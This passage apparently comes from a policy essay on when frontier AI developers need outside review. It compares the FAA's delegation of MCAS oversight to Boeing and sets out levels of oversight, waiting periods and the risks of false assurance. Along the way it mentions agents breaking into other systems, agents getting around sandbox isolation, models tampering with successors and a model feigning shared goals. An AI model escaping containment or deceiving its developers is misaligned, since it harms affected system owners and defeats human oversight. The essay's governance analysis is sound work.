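During development, Boeing also changed MCAS so that it could operate at lower speeds and move the tail much further. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed didn't know about this change. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived that group about MCAS. The FAA had stop authority over the whole aircraft, so the arrangement was formally level 4, but oversight of the software that caused the crashes was much closer to internal review.

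Delegation was a reasonable response to the FAA's shortage of engineers. The failures came from delegating a new and dangerous feature, putting pressure on the people who checked it, and not having outsiders re-examine it when it changed. In 2020 Congress limited what the FAA could delegate and prohibited interference with the employees who act for the agency. An AI developer that increases a model's permissions halfway through an approved run is also changing a design after its review, and should have to go back to the reviewers.

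The FAA also made a mistake that more independence from Boeing might not have prevented. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after that estimate. An outside party with the authority to stop a project also has to decide in advance what evidence would lead it to do so.

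### Four decisions

The table applies the five questions to four decisions that a frontier developer might face.

| | Releasing a weaker model | Large training run with internet tools | Internal use of a model that does research autonomously | Weakening a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | Users, but the added risk is small | Owners of any system the model attacks | Potentially everyone | Whoever the rule protects |
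| Can the company undo it? | Yes, if it hosts the model | No, once the model has broken into another system | Perhaps not, if the model has tampered with its successors | Usually, until someone relies on the weaker rule |
| Shared blind spot or interest? | Less important, since the public has used stronger models | Both | Both, and a strong interest in speed | A strong interest |
| Can outsiders check later? | Yes, with their own tests | Yes, if the records are complete | Only in part | Yes, if the company publishes both versions |
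| Is there time? | Yes | Yes, before the run | Yes | Yes |
| Level | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Internal review is enough for a model that is weaker than its predecessor in every dangerous ability. A model can have a lower average score than its predecessor but be better at designing viruses, so the developer should compare the two on each dangerous ability. It should also check that the new model's safeguards are at least as good. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should compare the model with others whose weights are already public, because it can't recall the model later and users can remove the safeguards.

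A company should also compare each new model with the last one that outsiders reviewed. If each release is 2% more capable than the one before, the company could call each one similar to its predecessor, yet the 35th would be twice as capable as the starting point.

A training run with internet tools needs an outside party that can stop it, mainly because of the break-ins of 2026. Mathur reports that Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei thinks this is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. Because so many weaknesses went undiscovered until recently, no developer should rely on its own opinion that a sandbox will contain the run.

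The outside party could examine the plan before the run and try to break the sandbox. If it found nothing serious, the run would start, and embedded reviewers could still pause it. They would need a trigger for doing so, such as an agent reaching a computer outside the approved list. OpenAI resumed training in October without live internet access, which removes much of the danger. Level 3 would be enough for such a run if outsiders had confirmed that the isolation worked. Their confirmation is needed because agents have found ways around isolation before.

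The case for a joint decision is strongest when a model will do research autonomously. A model that helps train its successors could pass a fault on to all of them, and AI systems may produce much of the evidence reviewers would use to look for that fault. The company also gains more from speed here than anywhere else. Outsiders would struggle to check the decision later, as METR's redacted study of Anthropic shows. They should therefore take part before the company makes it.

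Anthropic's policy already provides a usable trigger. It requires the company's risk reports to cover any model used internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Smaller trials with few permissions could stay at level 3, because staff could read most of what the model did and throw the results away. The joint decision would come when the company wanted to move from those trials to large-scale use, and approval would cover a particular model and set of permissions.

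Time is the main practical difficulty. InfoCom reports that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can work on its successors, and that Anthropic plans to try 14 days voluntarily. METR needed 11 weeks to study the pace of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's own policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a report. A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore allow a serious outside review. Fourteen days would be enough to repeat some tests and read some transcripts only if the reviewers already knew the company's systems. Waiting also achieves little unless people outside the company are allowed to examine the model during that time.

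Some critics don't think any review would be enough for the most capable systems. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control" and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. Amodei says a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. A joint decision doesn't settle this disagreement, but it lets someone other than the developer refuse approval if the evidence never becomes good enough.

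When a company weakens a safety rule, published outside review is usually enough, because the rule is easy to restore on paper and anyone can compare the old text with the new. The review should come before the change takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which may give outsiders no notice. A 30-day notice period would cause little trouble, since few rule changes are urgent.

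Outsiders should also judge which changes are minor. In its note on the "clarifications" in version 3.1, Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" to how it defines the threshold for automated research. These may well have been improvements, but they affected a definition that determines when Anthropic needs an outside review.

Rules that restrict irreversible steps have to be an exception. Suppose a rule says that a company can't let a model do autonomous research without an outside body's agreement. If published criticism were the only obstacle to deleting that rule, the company could delete it on Monday and have the model start the research on Tuesday. So if a rule requires someone's approval, weakening the rule should require their approval too.

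### Delay

If a developer sent 50 decisions a year to outside reviewers and waited 30 days for each, one after another, it would wait more than four years. Sending only three would take 90 days, much of which could overlap with other work. Most objections about delay are therefore reasons to choose carefully which decisions go to outside review.

Some delay remains, and it can set a developer back against its competitors. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But no incident forced Anthropic to postpone, so a developer can evidently tolerate a delay of several weeks when its managers think the reason is good enough.

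If reviewers miss their deadline on a routine step, the company could go ahead. If the step could do irreversible harm, the company should wait by default, and a quick appeal should settle whether the reviewers or the company caused the delay.

### Outsiders who know less

An outsider can be useful even when insiders are better reviewers. Developers can fairly say their own staff know more about their systems than any visitor could learn in a month. But in the earlier voting example, an outsider who missed more unsafe steps than any insider still prevented most of the failures that the insiders' blind spot would have caused.

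Reviewers do need a minimum level of knowledge, however, and the FAA's experience with MCAS shows what can happen without it. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developer's goals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations work together or subcontract parts of an audit when no single one has all the necessary expertise. A regulator with stop authority would also need some technical staff of its own. Without them, it could only choose which company expert to believe.

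### False assurance

Outside review can make a system less safe if insiders become less careful because they expect someone else to find the mistakes. In the cost illustration, outsiders catch half of the unsafe steps that pass internal review. If the company's staff then let through twice as many, the company would spend $10 million on outside review without reducing the number that reach the public. Managers should therefore keep measuring how often internal review misses faults that outsiders later find.

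The public can also read too much into the fact that a review took place. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They opened by plainly stating these terms and how little they had seen, which is the right way to prevent false assurance. A company that quoted only their conclusions would make its readers too confident.

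A reviewer's willingness to disagree, as METR did over Anthropic's February risk report, is some reason to take its approval seriously. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This would help with careless reviewers, but not with faults nobody yet knows how to test for.

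### Rivals who don't follow

A careful developer that accepts outside review might lose months and let a careless one take the lead. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute.

This objection is much weaker for some risks than for others. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people write malicious code, holding back a similar model may prevent little harm. But a competitor's recklessness doesn't excuse a developer whose own agents break into a hospital's computers, because containing those agents would have prevented the break-in.

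How hard it is for a company to go first also depends on the level of oversight. Giving outsiders evidence and letting them publish takes staff time but needn't stop any work, so a company can adopt levels 2 and 3 on its own. It is much harder for one company to accept a wait of up to 90 days before using each new model for research, because it could lose its lead to a rival that doesn't wait. Levels 4 and 5 will probably need a law that binds every leading developer in a country. Amodei similarly argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

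Developers bound by a national law would still compete with foreign rivals. Mathur reports that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei wants to protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. He argues that this would give American developers room to be more careful. The plan depends on those controls working, and even if they do, a waiting period for every new model would gradually use up some of the lead.

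Companies can also make promises that depend on what others do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to match or exceed their precautions and to delay its own work until it does. That evidence is hard to get because a company has little reason to believe a rival's description of its own safeguards. Outside reviewers who work at several companies could provide it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessors might one day check whether developers are keeping a shared promise to slow down.
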